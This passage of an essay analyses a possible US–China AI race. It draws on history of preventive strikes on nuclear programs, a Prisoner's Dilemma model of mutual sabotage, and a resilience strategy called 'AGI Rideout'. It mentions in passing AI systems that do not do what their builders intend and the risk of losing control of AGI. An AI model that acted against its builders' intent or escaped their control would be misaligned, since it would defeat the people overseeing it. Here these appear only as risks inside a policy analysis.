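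Nuclear weapons probably make restraint even more likely. Some American officials wanted to strike the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities in 1969, but neither attack happened. The exception in Fuhrmann's account is Iraq, which fired missiles at Israel's Dimona plant during the 1991 Gulf War and missed. A US–China contest over AI would be between two nuclear powers, so the low rate of peacetime strikes is a better guide than the longer list of wartime strikes.

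All these figures cover military attacks and leave out malware, so they can't show how often governments chose secret sabotage. They are stronger evidence against bombing as a first step than against hacking.

*Attacking the Atom* finds that peacetime strikes delayed the target's nuclear program modestly, while wartime strikes often missed or failed because the attacker didn't know where the important facilities were. The attacks that did delay a program came long before the threat was imminent, when they were hardest to justify under international law. An AI saboteur could face a similar problem. A program is easiest to set back while it is small and concentrated, but at that stage few leaders would be frightened enough to order an attack.

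### Root's game of mutual sabotage

History suggests that states have often shown restraint, but the one-round game in Root's RAND paper ends with both sides attacking. The payoffs below are invented, not Root's, but they form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each cell gives the American payoff first, then the Chinese one.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
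| **United States sabotages** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 points by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 by sabotaging and 1 by cooperating. Sabotage is one point better either way, and the same is true for China. Both therefore sabotage and get 2 points each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. This outcome is an equilibrium because neither country can do better by changing its choice alone.

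Root's result depends on assuming that sabotage always works and adds no risk of war. Suppose instead that each country would lose 100 points in a war and that sabotaging the rival raises the chance of war by 2 percentage points. A country that sabotages its rival then loses 2 points on average from the added risk and still gains only 1, so each country does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. With these numbers, any added risk above 1 percentage point reverses the result.

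But a leader who thinks the rival is about to gain a monopoly on power would expect a much larger gain from sabotage. If that gain were worth 20 points, the leader would accept up to 20 percentage points of added war risk. How much leaders believe they would lose by finishing second may explain why Root's equilibrium differs from the record of restraint.

The game also gives each country only one decision, so neither can punish the other later. In standard game theory, repeating the game can make cooperation possible. Suppose each country cooperates until the other attacks, then sabotages in every later round. A country that attacks gains 1 point immediately but loses 1 point in each later round, so cooperation can last if there is always at least a 50 percent chance of another round.

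In Root's model, however, repeated rounds make the rivalry less stable. This could be because, in the AI race, a country can't punish sabotage it hasn't noticed, and the loser may never get another turn if one round produces decisive AI.

The outlook is more hopeful in the last version of the model, where Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, including misuse, the spread of the technology, and AI systems that don't do what their builders intend. These dangers could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation, because winning is worth less if the AI might also destroy the winner.

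A model's predictions also depend on the options it gives countries. RAND has published another model of the race in which countries decide whether to accelerate their own development, weighing the advantage of being first against risks such as losing control of AGI. It can't predict sabotage because it doesn't include sabotage as an option. Root's model can, but it is a one-round game in which both countries move at once, so an equilibrium of mutual sabotage doesn't establish who would attack first or whether the attack would involve hackers, insiders or missiles.

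### Riding out the race

Frelinger and Mueller, also at RAND, propose to change the incentives instead of predicting where they lead. Their "AGI Rideout" strategy draws on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. It combines a more resilient AI industry with new ways to counter whatever AI-enabled weapons an adversary develops. The aim is to avoid disaster whichever way the race goes and to leave later leaders as many choices as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

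Resilience would directly change the payoffs in the table, where the attacker gains 1 point from sabotage and the victim loses 2. If backups and dispersed data centers cut both figures by three-quarters, the attacker would gain only a quarter of a point, and an added risk of war above a quarter of a percentage point would make the attack a bad idea. Mutual sabotage would also do less harm, leaving each country with 2.75 points instead of 2.

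The second part of Rideout, reliable defenses against Chinese AI-enabled weapons, might reduce the American temptation to sabotage China's AI programs. A president who expected the United States to survive coming second would have less reason to gamble on a secret attack. American resilience makes attacking the United States less worthwhile for China, but it doesn't reduce that temptation. Hendrycks and colleagues would object that a real strategic monopoly would overwhelm any defenses of this kind. Nobody knows how to defend against a superweapon that doesn't exist yet, so this part has to rely on spotting new threats early and responding fast.

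Rideout would also take years, because companies have to build the extra data centers and connect them to power. Meanwhile, China could see that it was losing its chance to set back the American program easily. That is the kind of preventive motive Levy describes, and it would be strongest shortly before the work was finished.
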